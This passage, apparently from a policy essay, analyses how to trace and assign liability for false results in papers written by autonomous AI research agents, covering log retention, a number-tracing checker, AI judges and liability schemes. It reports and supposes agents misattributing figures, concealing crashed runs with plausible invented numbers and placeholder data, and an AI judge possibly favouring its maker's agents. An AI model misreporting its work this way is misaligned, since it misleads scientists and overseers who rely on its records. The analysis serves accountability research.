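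An inquiry also needs the table's edit history, because an agent may rewrite a table many times. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) suggests an append-only log, where an agent can add entries but not remove them. If the agent replaced 89.2 with 94.1, the log would still show the change. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) mentions another scheme, F(AI)2R, that records human and AI contributions together and notes whether anyone has verified them. Without a record like this, a committee may never learn who put the wrong figure in the table.

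### How the evidence disappears

The other group in the running case took eight months to find the error. When customers connect their own software to OpenAI's models, OpenAI by default keeps the prompts and responses in its monitoring logs for up to 30 days. If the agent's code ran in a temporary workspace on OpenAI's computers, the files there are deleted when the workspace expires. Large customers can get compliance logs, but OpenAI keeps those for 30 days too, and customers must download them to keep them longer.

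Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same 30-day default for customers who connect their own software, although the company keeps material for up to two years if its filters flag a breach of its usage policy. A wrong accuracy score would not trigger those filters. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, its coding agent, Claude Code, saves transcripts on the user's computer and deletes them after 30 days unless the user changes a setting. But Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that the company does not automatically delete transcripts from the agents it hosts. So whether a university still has its records after 30 days could depend on which Anthropic product it used.

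Some customers arrange for the vendor to keep no logs, often to protect confidential data. The university's own copy may then be the only one. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes the two companies diverging on log retention in August, but their dispute is about catching attackers, and neither keeps logs for misconduct committees.

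If the developer has retired the model version that wrote the paper, nobody outside the company can test it. A dated name, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, identifies the version, whereas a general product name may later refer to a different one. Downloaded models, whose developers are the hardest to sue, may be the easiest to test because laboratories can keep a copy for as long as they like.

A laboratory can help investigators trace a false result by saving all its records. The University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research* tells researchers to keep all their chat logs with their other records. Some universities are less clear, and Ankura notes that the Office of Research Integrity's August guidance does not specify which AI materials to keep. Ankura also warns that the evidence may be spread over personal devices, browser sessions and other companies' platforms, where an investigator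 may struggle to find it.

### What *Beyond fabrication* found

Even when the records are complete, someone has to search them, and a paper may contain hundreds of numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could study this problem because Lee and colleagues had released the agents' files with the papers from *Into the Unknown*.

The analysis began with the judge's 540 verdicts, four for each of the 135 papers. The paper failed on integrity in 450 verdicts, was incomplete in 86, and fell short of the scientist's standard in 4. The judge found a fault in 52 per cent of its checks on whether the paper matched the code and in 38 per cent of its checks on whether numbers traced to the records. One paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320.

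These verdicts do not distinguish unsupported numbers that have no source from those taken from the wrong source, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings, not results. Of the other 211, 158 came from the right source, 47 came from the wrong source (misattributions) and 6 had no source. The researchers had deliberately included extra numbers that were easy to trace. After correcting for this, they estimated that 81 per cent of unsupported numbers were misattributions.

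Some of the false results were close to the truth, such as the result of a single run presented as the average of three. Others were bizarre. One paper gave 1.57 as the factor by which a method increased the number of quantum operations, but in the agent's files 1.57 was a time in seconds.

People who have the files do not always agree either. Two annotators, both members of the research team, gave the same label to 45 of the 48 numbers they both examined, up from 41 before one of them corrected four labels that broke the written rules. When that annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the first answers, 5 labels changed, all towards misattribution, so the study may slightly understate the problem.

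### How the checker works

The simplest automatic test is to search the agent's files for the reported number. This test cannot catch a misattributed number, which is in the files by definition. In the hand-labelled samples, it accepted 87 to 95 per cent of the numbers that lacked proper support.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also asks whether a matching number has the right label. It collects every number in the agent's result files but ignores text written for human readers, since a figure in the agent's prose is no proof that an experiment produced it. It then looks for values that match the paper's number after rounding. For each match, it compares C, the set of words around the number in the paper, with E, the set of words in the file name and label of the stored value:

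score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The numerator counts the words that the two sets share, and the denominator keeps long, general labels from matching everything. The score must be at least 0.12. The checker then repeats the search with ten slightly wrong values, called decoys, and certifies the real value only if it outscores every decoy. In one paper, the value 0.1000 matched 24 entries in the files. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker rightly did not certify the value.

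Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 (92 per cent) came from the right source. On papers the researchers had set aside for a final test, the count was 27 out of 29. But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of those it declined to certify were sound (57 per cent in the final test and 72 per cent in the earlier sample). A committee that treated every uncertified number as false would therefore usually be wrong.

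Under this formula, the checker could also certify the false number in the running case. Suppose the paper's table has the row label "new method", the column heading "accuracy" and the caption "results on standard set", and the agent stored 0.941 in a file called "results easy" under "new method accuracy". The two sets share four words out of seven, which gives a score of about 0.62, five times the threshold. Unless a decoy matched a similar entry, the checker would pass the number, because it counts shared words and has no way to identify "easy" and "standard" as the words that matter. If the agent had called the file "run 7" and the value "acc", the score would be zero. An institution that requires its agents to label both the data and the result precisely would help the people who read the files as well as the checker.

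A language model is better than the checker at recognizing sound numbers, but it also accepts more unsupported ones. Given the same evidence as the human annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 95 per cent of the properly sourced numbers. It also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7 of the 53. Among numbers not used to tune any of the methods, 51 of the 52 that both the checker and the model accepted were sound. A university could clear the numbers that both accept and have its staff check the rest.

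### When two judges disagree

The overall verdict on a paper is even less reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 papers for integrity and passed 12, while GPT-6-Astra, the official judge, had passed 6 of the same 30. They disagreed on eight papers, and Claude passed seven of those.

Each judge was highly consistent with itself, so the disagreements between judges were not random noise. GPT-6-Astra judged each paper's integrity four times, and its verdicts differed for only 11 of the 135 papers. Running the same judge again would therefore give a committee false confidence. Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's own agents, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The judges also ran in different scaffolds with different access to the files, and nobody checked which was right when they disagreed.

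A scientist's career should not depend on which company's model a university uses as a judge. An automated verdict is a good reason to start an inquiry, and the checker is especially useful because it shows which stored value it matched and where. But even a correct verdict that 94.1 came from the wrong test does not show whether the model, the instructions, the scaffold or a person put it there.

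### Which mistake counts as the cause?

Computer scientists have a similar problem when several AI agents work together and the task fails. *DCFA* (2026) says they usually look for the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a run may contain several steps whose correction could have done this, and follows the convention of blaming the earliest.

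*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses a different convention. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent assigned to catch such errors lets it through, this convention blames the second agent, because the task was still recoverable until the error got past it.

In the running case, the choice of convention determines who is blamed. The earliest mistake occurred when the agent wrote the wrong number, so a convention that blames the earliest mistake points to the developer or the scaffold's maker. Blaming the last missed chance points to the scientist, who could have opened the results file before signing. The scientist would then take the blame for nearly every error that a check could have caught, however badly the agent behaved. Engineers repairing a system can pick whichever convention helps them, but a tribunal would need a separate reason to excuse everyone else who could have prevented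 the error.

The search for the decisive error is also hard to automate. *DCFA* notes that methods that rely on a language model's own reasoning perform worse on long records, and a research agent may take thousands of steps.

### Rerunning the task

Investigators can get better evidence of what caused the error by experiment. They rerun the agent on the same task and data, changing only the model, then only the instructions, then only the scaffold. They also rerun the original set-up, because an agent that makes some choices at random may not repeat its mistake even when nothing has changed.

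Suppose they run each version 20 times and count the papers that report the wrong score. The results in this table are invented.

| Version | Papers with the wrong score (of 20) | Estimated chance that the original part caused the error |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 8 | |
| Different model | 2 | 75% |
| Different instructions | 7 | 13% |
| Different scaffold | 3 | 63% |

The estimates come from the drop in errors. With the other model, the wrong score appears 2 times instead of 8, so about three-quarters of the original errors would not have happened. If a tribunal asks only whether something was more likely than not a cause, the model and the scaffold meet the standard, but the instructions do not.

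The percentages add up to more than 100 because the causes interact. If the model guesses only when the scaffold has cut off a message, either a better model or a better scaffold would prevent most of the errors. The percentages therefore can't directly determine how much each party should pay.

Conversely, if the scaffold and the model each have a flaw that is enough to produce the error, replacing only one of them leaves the error in place, so neither appears to be at fault. To detect this, investigators would have to change two or three things at once. Testing every combination of the three changes takes eight versions instead of four.

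Results vary randomly between runs, so small tests are weak evidence. In the example, rerunning the original set-up once would produce a correct paper 60 per cent of the time, so one correct paper from a new model would prove very little. Even the gap between 8 errors in 20 runs and 2 in 20 is not conclusive, because a gap at least that large would appear about one time in fifteen if the model made no difference. Rarer errors take many more runs to detect. If an error occurred in 5 per cent of papers, 20 repeats of the original set-up would miss it more than a third of the time.

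Claude Opus 5.5 took a median of 5.3 hours per paper in *Into the Unknown*. At that speed, the four versions in the table would take 424 hours of computing time, and all eight combinations would take twice as long, although the investigators could run many at once. That much computing may be reasonable for a dispute over $150,000, but not for every doubtful number. If the laboratory saved its files just before the agent wrote the paper, the investigators could repeat only the write-up, which should take much less time, but they would miss any cause that arose earlier in the run.

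The result also depends on which replacement the investigators choose. Compared with the most honest model on the market, almost any other model might look like the cause, but a developer is not at fault just because a competitor's model is better. A fairer comparison would use the models and scaffolds that a careful laboratory could have chosen at the time.

Published benchmarks can't replace the test, because they often change several things at once. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that in *Into the Unknown*, the program that checked whether an agent had finished its work much more often failed to run for some Claude agents than for others. This fault may therefore account for some of the gap between models.

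The rerun also leaves out the supervising scientist. Whichever model or scaffold the agent used, the scientist helped cause the false publication by failing to open the results file.

### When the record is missing

None of these methods works without records. One solution is to make whoever should have kept a missing record bear the loss. The university would have to keep the execution log, the scaffold's settings and the random seeds, while the developer would keep the model available for testing and the scientist would keep the earlier drafts. If the log was missing, a tribunal would presume that it showed the university was at fault, unless the university could prove otherwise.

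Such a rule is easy to apply and gives the university less to gain by deleting its records. But it takes effect only after someone has found a false result, unlike a funder's inspections.

The presumption will sometimes be wrong. A laboratory that lost its files in a flood might have to pay for a defect in the model. If the university has deleted the log and the developer has retired the model, the presumptions count against both parties, and the tribunal still has to divide the loss. Laboratories that handle patient data also have good reasons to limit what they keep. An append-only log could help, because the proposal described in *AIPOCH Open-Science* would preserve the identity of each event even when access to its contents is restricted.

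US misconduct rules contain a rough counterpart. Under HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), destroying research records counts as evidence of misconduct if the accused person did so intentionally or knowingly after hearing of the allegation. Refusing to hand over records that the person claims to have also counts, though neither act proves misconduct by itself.

The rule would not help much in the running case. If a vendor deleted the logs after 30 days, the deletion was not a response to an allegation made seven months later. The rule also applies only to the accused individual, so it does not cover a university that kept no logs or a developer that retired its model. HHS lets committees draw conclusions from missing records in other circumstances but does not say when they should.

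The time limits are also a poor fit. The regulation generally covers misconduct up to six years before an allegation, and the institution must keep the evidence it secures for seven years after the case ends. But the duty to keep evidence covers only what still exists when the allegation arrives. A rule that placed the loss on the record-keeper would need a retention period that starts with the research, and six years would be a natural choice.

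The August guidance may already put part of this loss on the wrong person. According to the University of Arizona's summary, if a generative AI tool alters research data, the researcher must prove this was an honest error. The best proof would often be the log, which the university or a vendor may have deleted. It would be fairer to excuse a scientist who asked for the log before signing and did not get it, though they would still have to explain why they signed.

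## Can several parties share responsibility without each relying on the others?

It seems natural for the developer, the university and the scientist to share responsibility, since all three can contribute to one false number, but each may then leave the checking to the others. Exempting one of them entirely is no safer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that where several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that a rule exempts from liability will tend to do too little to prevent it.

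In the invented example from earlier, a false result does $100,000 of harm and outsiders discover one in ten. The developer's $200 fix halves the number of false results, and the university's $500 tracing removes 60 per cent of them. Together they bring the total cost down to $4,700 per project. A sharing scheme works in this example if it gives both parties a reason to act.

### Shares fixed in advance

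The simplest scheme sets each party's percentage of the loss in advance. Dividing a fixed loss this way weakens each party's incentive to take care. In the example, once the developer has made the fix, tracing saves $600 per project in expected sanctions. The university keeps only its own share of that saving, so it will spend $500 on tracing only if its share is at least 83 per cent. Once the university traces, the fix saves $400, so the developer will spend $200 on it only if its share is at least 50 per cent. Those two shares add up to 133 per cent, so no division gives both parties enough incentive.

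One advantage of fixed shares is that nobody has to prove who made the mistake. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests a way to keep some of this advantage while still rewarding care. It borrows from the US Superfund rules on the cost of cleaning up polluted sites, under which each contributor owes a share and must provide evidence if it thinks it should owe less. In the running case, the developer, the scaffold's maker and the university would each have a reason to keep records, because a party without them could not argue for a smaller share.

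### Shares that follow fault

A party gains more from taking care if careful parties owe nothing. Suppose the developer has made the fix and the scientist has done nothing wrong. A university that does not trace its numbers is then the only careless party and bears the whole loss. Its expected sanction is $1,000 per project, which it can avoid entirely by spending $500 on tracing.

According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Colorado adopted a rule of this kind in 2026. The rule divides liability between developers and deployers by relative fault, but only in discrimination cases over decisions that an automated system materially influenced.

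If each party owes only its own share of the fault, the injured party may not recover its full loss. Suppose a tribunal finds the university 50 per cent at fault for the other group's $150,000 loss, the developer 40 per cent and the scientist 10 per cent. If the developer has closed down and the scientist has no money, the group gets only the university's $75,000. Under joint and several liability, the group could collect the full $150,000 from the university. The university would then seek a contribution of $60,000 from the developer and $15,000 from the scientist, and would bear the loss if they could not pay.

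This gives the university a reason to choose a developer that is likely to stay in business. But the rule can be harsh on defendants with money. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 injury in which the victim is 1 per cent at fault, a rich defendant 1 per cent and a poor one 98 per cent. The victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant. Some US states therefore apply the rule only to defendants whose share of the fault is above a threshold, often 50 or 51 per cent. A poor defendant has less to fear, because few universities would pursue a postdoctoral researcher for $15,000.

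Any fault-based scheme also depends on people assigning fault sensibly, and they may not when a machine is involved. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans, acting as mock jurors, to assign fault in two of four stories in which generative AI contributed to a harm, such as a fake kidnapping or a loss of data. Of the participants, 36 per cent put some of the fault on the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked for the fault to be divided again. Participants often moved the AI's share to the victim or the person using the system, instead of the company that deployed it. They did so in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where they had blamed the AI, depending on how one counts.

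In science, jurors might assign that share to the supervising scientist or to the group that trusted the paper. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. Under this rule, shifting fault onto a user who cannot pay would not reduce the victim's compensation, but shifting fault onto the victim still could. The evidence is fairly thin, because the participants worked alone and online and none of the stories concerned a false research result.

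### The institution pays first

The university could also compensate the other group and then recover part of the money from the developer. The group would only have to find the university named on the paper. The university and the developer, which have contracts and lawyers, would settle how to split the cost.

The terms of that recovery determine whether the university traces its numbers. If it can always get back 60 per cent, it keeps only $240 of the $600 that tracing saves. Tracing costs $500, so it stops. Suppose instead that it can get back 60 per cent only if it traced its numbers. With the developer's fix in place, an untraced project costs the university $1,000 in expected sanctions. A traced one costs $660, made up of $500 for the tracing and $160 for its part of the remaining loss, so the university traces. The developer now bears 60 per cent of the loss on every traced project,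 so it makes the $200 fix, which saves it $240.

The two parties take both precautions and together pay exactly $100,000 for each false result discovered, with no additional fine to the state. The scheme avoids the problem Holmstrom described because others can observe whether the university traced its numbers.

This arrangement would fail under present contracts. If the developer's terms cap its liability at a year's fees, which is $3,000 in the running case, the developer has almost nothing to lose. To fix this, the law would have to set the developer's percentage, or universities would have to negotiate as a group. A flat 60 per cent would also make the model's developer pay for some errors that came from another company's scaffold.

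### A separate penalty for each duty

Each party can have its own duty and its own penalty for neglecting it, whatever the others did, so the parties need not divide one loss. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns agents that act for people on online platforms, drafts a list of such separate responsibilities. The agent's provider would answer for missing logs, misleading claims of compliance and actions outside the agent's permissions. The account holder would answer for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings.

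For research, the developer's duty might be to make the training fix, the university's to do the tracing and keep logs, and the scientist's to compare the main result with its source, which costs about $100. Suppose this comparison catches one in ten of the remaining errors, and a party that breached its duty pays $100,000 whenever a false result is discovered. If the others comply, a university that skips its tracing expects to pay $900 per project, a developer that skips the fix $720, and a scientist who skips the comparison $400. Complying costs each party less than that, so all three comply and the total cost falls to $4,400.

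If each party has its own clear duties, none gains by hoping that another will catch the error. But if everyone complies and a false result still gets through, those harmed by it receive nothing, so the scheme prevents harm better than it compensates for it. It also depends on someone writing good duties and revising them as agents change, and a party that has met its own duties has no reason to do more.

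### The manufacturer pays when everyone was careful

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a rule they call manufacturer residual liability for losses caused by machines such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. A careless operator or victim bears the loss, as under ordinary negligence rules. If both took due care, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect.

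In their model, the expected loss is

(w × z / r) × p(x, y) × L

Here x and y are the care that the operator and victim take, w and z are how much each does the risky activity, r is the manufacturer's spending on safety research, and L is the size of the loss. The probability p falls as x and y rise. An operator who meets the standard of care owes nothing, and so has a reason to meet it. The manufacturer bears the whole remaining loss and chooses r to minimise r plus that loss. It spends until another dollar of research prevents only a dollar of harm, which happens when r² = w × z × p × L. This is also the best amount for society. If people use the robot four times as much, the manufacturer should spend twice as much on research.

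A court can find out whether a laboratory traced its numbers, but it can hardly judge whether a developer should have spent another $1 million on honesty training. Under the rule, the developer pays regardless of how much it spent, so the court doesn't have to decide that.

In the example, the university traces its numbers to escape liability. The developer then expects to pay $800 in liability per project without the fix and $400 with it, so it makes the $200 fix. In a competitive market, the fixed model would also be cheaper, because its price has to cover $600 (the fix and the remaining liability) instead of $800. Because of the lower price, universities would tend to buy the honest model even if they couldn't tell it from a dishonest one.

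Another advantage is that manufacturers would have a reason to keep records. Evidence that the operator was careless frees the manufacturer from paying, so Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to build in recorders, like an aircraft's black box. A developer in that position would have little reason to delete its customers' logs after 30 days.

Careful operators pay nothing for the harm that remains, so they will use the robot too much. Guerra and colleagues propose that the manufacturer charge a fee for each use equal to the liability that use adds. In the example, the fee would be $400 per project. But outsiders discover only one false result in ten, so the fee would cover only a tenth of the $4,000 of harm that remains.

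A more serious weakness is that the developer owes nothing when its customers are careless. The fix costs $200 on every project but saves the developer $400 only on projects where the university traced its numbers. If 30 per cent of projects qualify, the average saving is $120, less than the fix costs, and the developer won't make it. The fix is worth making only if universities trace their numbers on at least half of the projects. Guerra and colleagues assume that the rule alone will make operators careful, which is doubtful for laboratories that have little money or rarely get caught.

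They also treat the operator as one party, so in research the rule would have to specify whether a scientist's carelessness frees the developer from liability when the university did everything right. The rule needs a human operator with some control over the machine, and it cannot make a manufacturer pay if it has gone out of business. No legal system had tried the rule when they wrote. Parisi's later *Liability or no liability?* considers placing the remaining losses on third parties more generally. For a research agent, these might include the scaffold's maker.

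### Warranties and indemnities

A developer could take on part of the loss by contract. It might promise that its agent will label each number with the run that produced it, and agree to pay a fixed sum if the logs show otherwise. With tracing in place, the developer in the example would find the fix worthwhile only if that sum exceeded $50,000.

Such a promise also helps buyers identify the developer with the more honest model, because that developer can charge less for it. A $100,000 warranty would cost a developer $400 per project if it has made the fix and $800 if it has not. The warranty should apply only if the university kept its logs and heeded the agent's warnings, because an unconditional indemnity would let the university neglect both.

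Nguyen and colleagues leave developers and deployers to divide responsibility by contract, since both are usually corporations that can bargain. That seems optimistic for a single university negotiating with a very large AI company, though less so for a national purchasing group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also notes that contracts divide losses between provider and deployer but do nothing for the person harmed. A research group harmed by the fabricated work would need another rule that makes the university pay.

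### Insurance priced on monitoring

People with insurance have less to lose from carelessness, a problem called moral hazard. Car insurers reduce it by tracking how customers drive. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how insurers could do the same for AI with system logs and runtime monitoring.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) prices each task by the customer, the assets the agent can affect and the record of what the agent did. In a simulated portfolio, this cut the average pricing error from about $17,700 to $569. A flat price per product had overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 a task and undercharged some financial firms by up to $55,000. The researchers calculated the losses with rules that drew on the same records, which gave their method a built-in advantage.

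Xu and colleagues' other result matters more for prevention. An accurate premium only moves a loss from one party to another. To reduce losses, the insurer has to step in before the agent does something irreversible. They tested early intervention on 1,000 real records of coding agents, with a rule that called for a review or a restricted environment whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost. The average of the worst 5 per cent of losses fell by 72 per cent. An insurer of research agents might similarly require a person to check any number that fails automatic tracing before the paper is released.

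Research is hard to insure this way. Xu and colleagues argue that insurers can price an agent's risk only if it has a defined role with limited permissions, because otherwise its records aren't comparable enough. An agent that always analyses cell images might qualify, but one whose tasks change with the laboratory's needs would not. Many projects can also suffer losses at the same time. If a bad model update led to $100,000 claims on 500 projects, the insurer would owe $50 million, and signing up more users of the same model would not spread the risk.

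An insurer also pays only for false results that someone discovers. In the earlier log-keeping example, a university that traced its numbers and deleted the logs expected to pay $800 per project, compared with $2,400 if it kept them for outsiders to request. An insurer that took over those payments would have the same reason to want the logs deleted. It would want to see them before publication but might prefer that nobody saw them afterwards.

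Compulsory insurance would not solve this by itself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which is about the most advanced AI systems, favours a narrow and deep requirement over a broad and shallow one. If every laboratory had to buy a policy, many would probably buy the cheapest, with little monitoring.

### Proposals made for research agents

King would assign responsibility according to who controlled the action, who knew of the risk or could have foreseen it, who could have prevented the harm, and who had a formal duty. King considers it too simple to hold the scientist who presses the final button responsible for everything. Before using an autonomous system, the institution would draw up a "responsibility map" naming who may authorise each class of experiment, who monitors the work, who can suspend the system, who verifies the conclusions, who investigates failures and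 reports incidents, and who is legally and ethically accountable.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, written at Google DeepMind, argues that less needs to change, because scientists already work in teams across institutions with different roles, and agents would widen this collaboration without changing its nature. This depends on everyone being able to tell which human or agent took each action, and why. If agents hire one another, their contracts would include terms for failed experiments, and reviewers would read the detailed records to decide whether the design or the execution was at fault.

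In the running case, a complete log would show that the agent took 94.1 from the wrong run, but not who was supposed to notice. Existing practice does not settle who should catch such errors in an agent's draft. King's map would identify that party, but King does not rank the four criteria, and they can point to different parties. The developer controlled the training and could foresee that agents misreport numbers, the scientist could most easily have caught this error, and the university decides who has the formal duty.

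The university could therefore use the map to assign every duty to the scientist. King guards against this by requiring that human reviewers have enough information, time, authority and competence to intervene. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that recording a company further down the supply chain as the owner of a system does not make it responsible for layers it cannot control. Neither principle lets a university impose duties on the developer. Those would still have to come from law or contract.

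It is not always obvious who is responsible for a risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that suppliers may not disclose a known risk, may not know that they created one, or may each supply a sound part that fails in combination with the others. It proposes dividing responsibility by contribution, knowledge, control and preventive capacity, much as King does. A rule for residual losses is most useful when sound parts fail together, because a log can show the failure without identifying a defect, and nobody may have thought to include that failure on the map.

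*Agentic Economies* also makes a more novel proposal, which avoids the question of fault. Part of the income from a discovery would be withheld until an independent laboratory had reproduced the result. The university in the running case would have had a good chance of losing that money. Most papers earn no royalties, but a funder could withhold part of a grant in the same way.

Other proposals from 2026 mostly hold one party responsible. Braun (2026), in the *Nature* essay *Who is responsible when AI helps to write science?*, considers scientists who use generative AI. According to IHS's *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility*, Braun wants human researchers to remain responsible for the claims, and papers to specify where AI shaped each person's contribution, under a framework called CRediT-AI. For autonomous systems, Bisht and colleagues instead expect the system's creator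 to hold both the responsibility and the credit, at least at first. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, places accountability on an identifiable human or organization that operates the agent, backed by records of the agent's actions and the model it used.

Braun's principle and Bisht and colleagues' expectation are easier to apply than a map, and Braun's disclosures would help an inquiry. But the developer and the university would have little at stake if Braun's principle were the only rule, and the scientist would have little reason to open the results file if Bisht and colleagues' expectation were.

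### Four test cases

The schemes differ most when one party is clearly the problem. In each of these invented cases, the other group loses $150,000.

- A developer has trained its model, without meaning to, to conceal failed runs. When a run crashes, the agent writes plausible numbers into the results file. The university traces the paper's numbers to that file, and the scientist checks them too.
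- A university demands a paper a month, forbids its agents to report failure and keeps no logs.
- An agent puts a note at the top of the draft to warn that 94.1 may come from the easier images. The scientist deletes the note and signs.
- Someone with $30,000 in savings runs a free downloaded model at home and posts the paper online without checking it. The model's developer is abroad and out of reach.

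The table assumes the group has a valid legal claim and can prove what happened. Under the first scheme, each party bears a third. The insured party is the university, which answers first. "Able" means whoever pays could have prevented the false result. A party "relaxes" if the scheme leaves it with too little reason to take care.

| Scheme | Concealed failures | No logs | Ignored warning | Lone user |
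|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | All three pay; only the developer was able; developer relaxes | All three pay; mainly the university was able; university relaxes | All three pay; mainly the scientist was able; scientist relaxes | User pays up to $30,000 (able); user and developer relax |
| Joint and several liability | Developer (able); nobody relaxes | University (able); scientist relaxes | Scientist (able), or the university if also at fault; scientist relaxes | User, up to $30,000 (able); user and developer relax |
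| Institution first, with recourse | University (unable), then developer (able); developer relaxes if a contract caps its part | University (able); scientist relaxes | University (able to block the paper); scientist relaxes | No institution to pay; user and developer relax |
| Separate duties | Developer (able); nobody relaxes | University (able); nobody relaxes | Scientist (able); nobody relaxes | User, up to $30,000 (able); user and developer relax |
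| Residual manufacturer liability | Developer (able); nobody relaxes | University (able); developer relaxes if many customers are like this | Scientist or employer (able); developer relaxes if many customers are like this | User, up to $30,000 (able); user and developer relax |
| Warranty alone | Developer pays the university, not the group (able); developer partly relaxes | Nobody; university relaxes | Nobody; scientist relaxes | Nobody; user and developer relax |
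| Monitored insurance | Insurer (unable); developer relaxes unless its model costs more to insure | University, if the insurer refuses cover (able); scientist relaxes | Insurer (able to require a block); scientist relaxes | User, uninsured, up to $30,000 (able); user and developer relax |

The concealed failures are realistic. Yang and colleagues cite log analyses in which agents whose code had failed generated placeholder data and carried on as if the analysis had worked. When the developer's design keeps the user (here, the scientist) from seeing what the agent is doing, *Operational Agency* (2026) rejects the defence that the user should have stepped in, because the user's failure to do so was foreseeable. Joint and several liability reaches the right party here only if the tribunal finds the university blameless, because a finding of even 1 per cent fault would let the group collect the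 full $150,000 from the university.

Monitored insurance has the unusual advantage that an insurer can act before any false paper appears, by refusing to cover a university that keeps no logs. The refusal would matter only if a funder required the university to be insured.

The ignored warning is the clearest case for penalizing the scientist personally, because the scientist could see the information and acting on it would have taken almost no effort. The university could also have set its submission system to hold back any draft with an unresolved warning. But if warnings always shift the loss to the scientist, a developer can protect itself by having the agent warn about every number. A warning should shift the loss only if it identifies a particular figure and gives a reason to doubt it.

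Every scheme works badly in the lone user's case, because at most $30,000 of the $150,000 is available and nobody was monitoring the agent. Guerra and colleagues mention a different rule, by Hay and Spier (2005), under which the manufacturer covers the shortfall when a user cannot pay. This rule could make a company that releases a model for commercial reasons pay, but not a developer beyond the courts' reach. It might also lead some groups to stop releasing models.

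Controls at publication look more promising. *AICID* (2026) proposes identifiers for AI authors that link each one to the human who deployed it, so a journal at least knows whom to contact. Törnberg suggests that journals for autonomous agents charge operators for each submission in credits earned by doing adequate reviews. This would limit how many papers one person could post, although Törnberg warns that credits may encourage superficial reviews and keep newcomers out. A preprint server could also require the results files with any agent-written paper. The user would still be unable to compensate others for a false result, but readers could compare the main number with its source before spending eight months on it.
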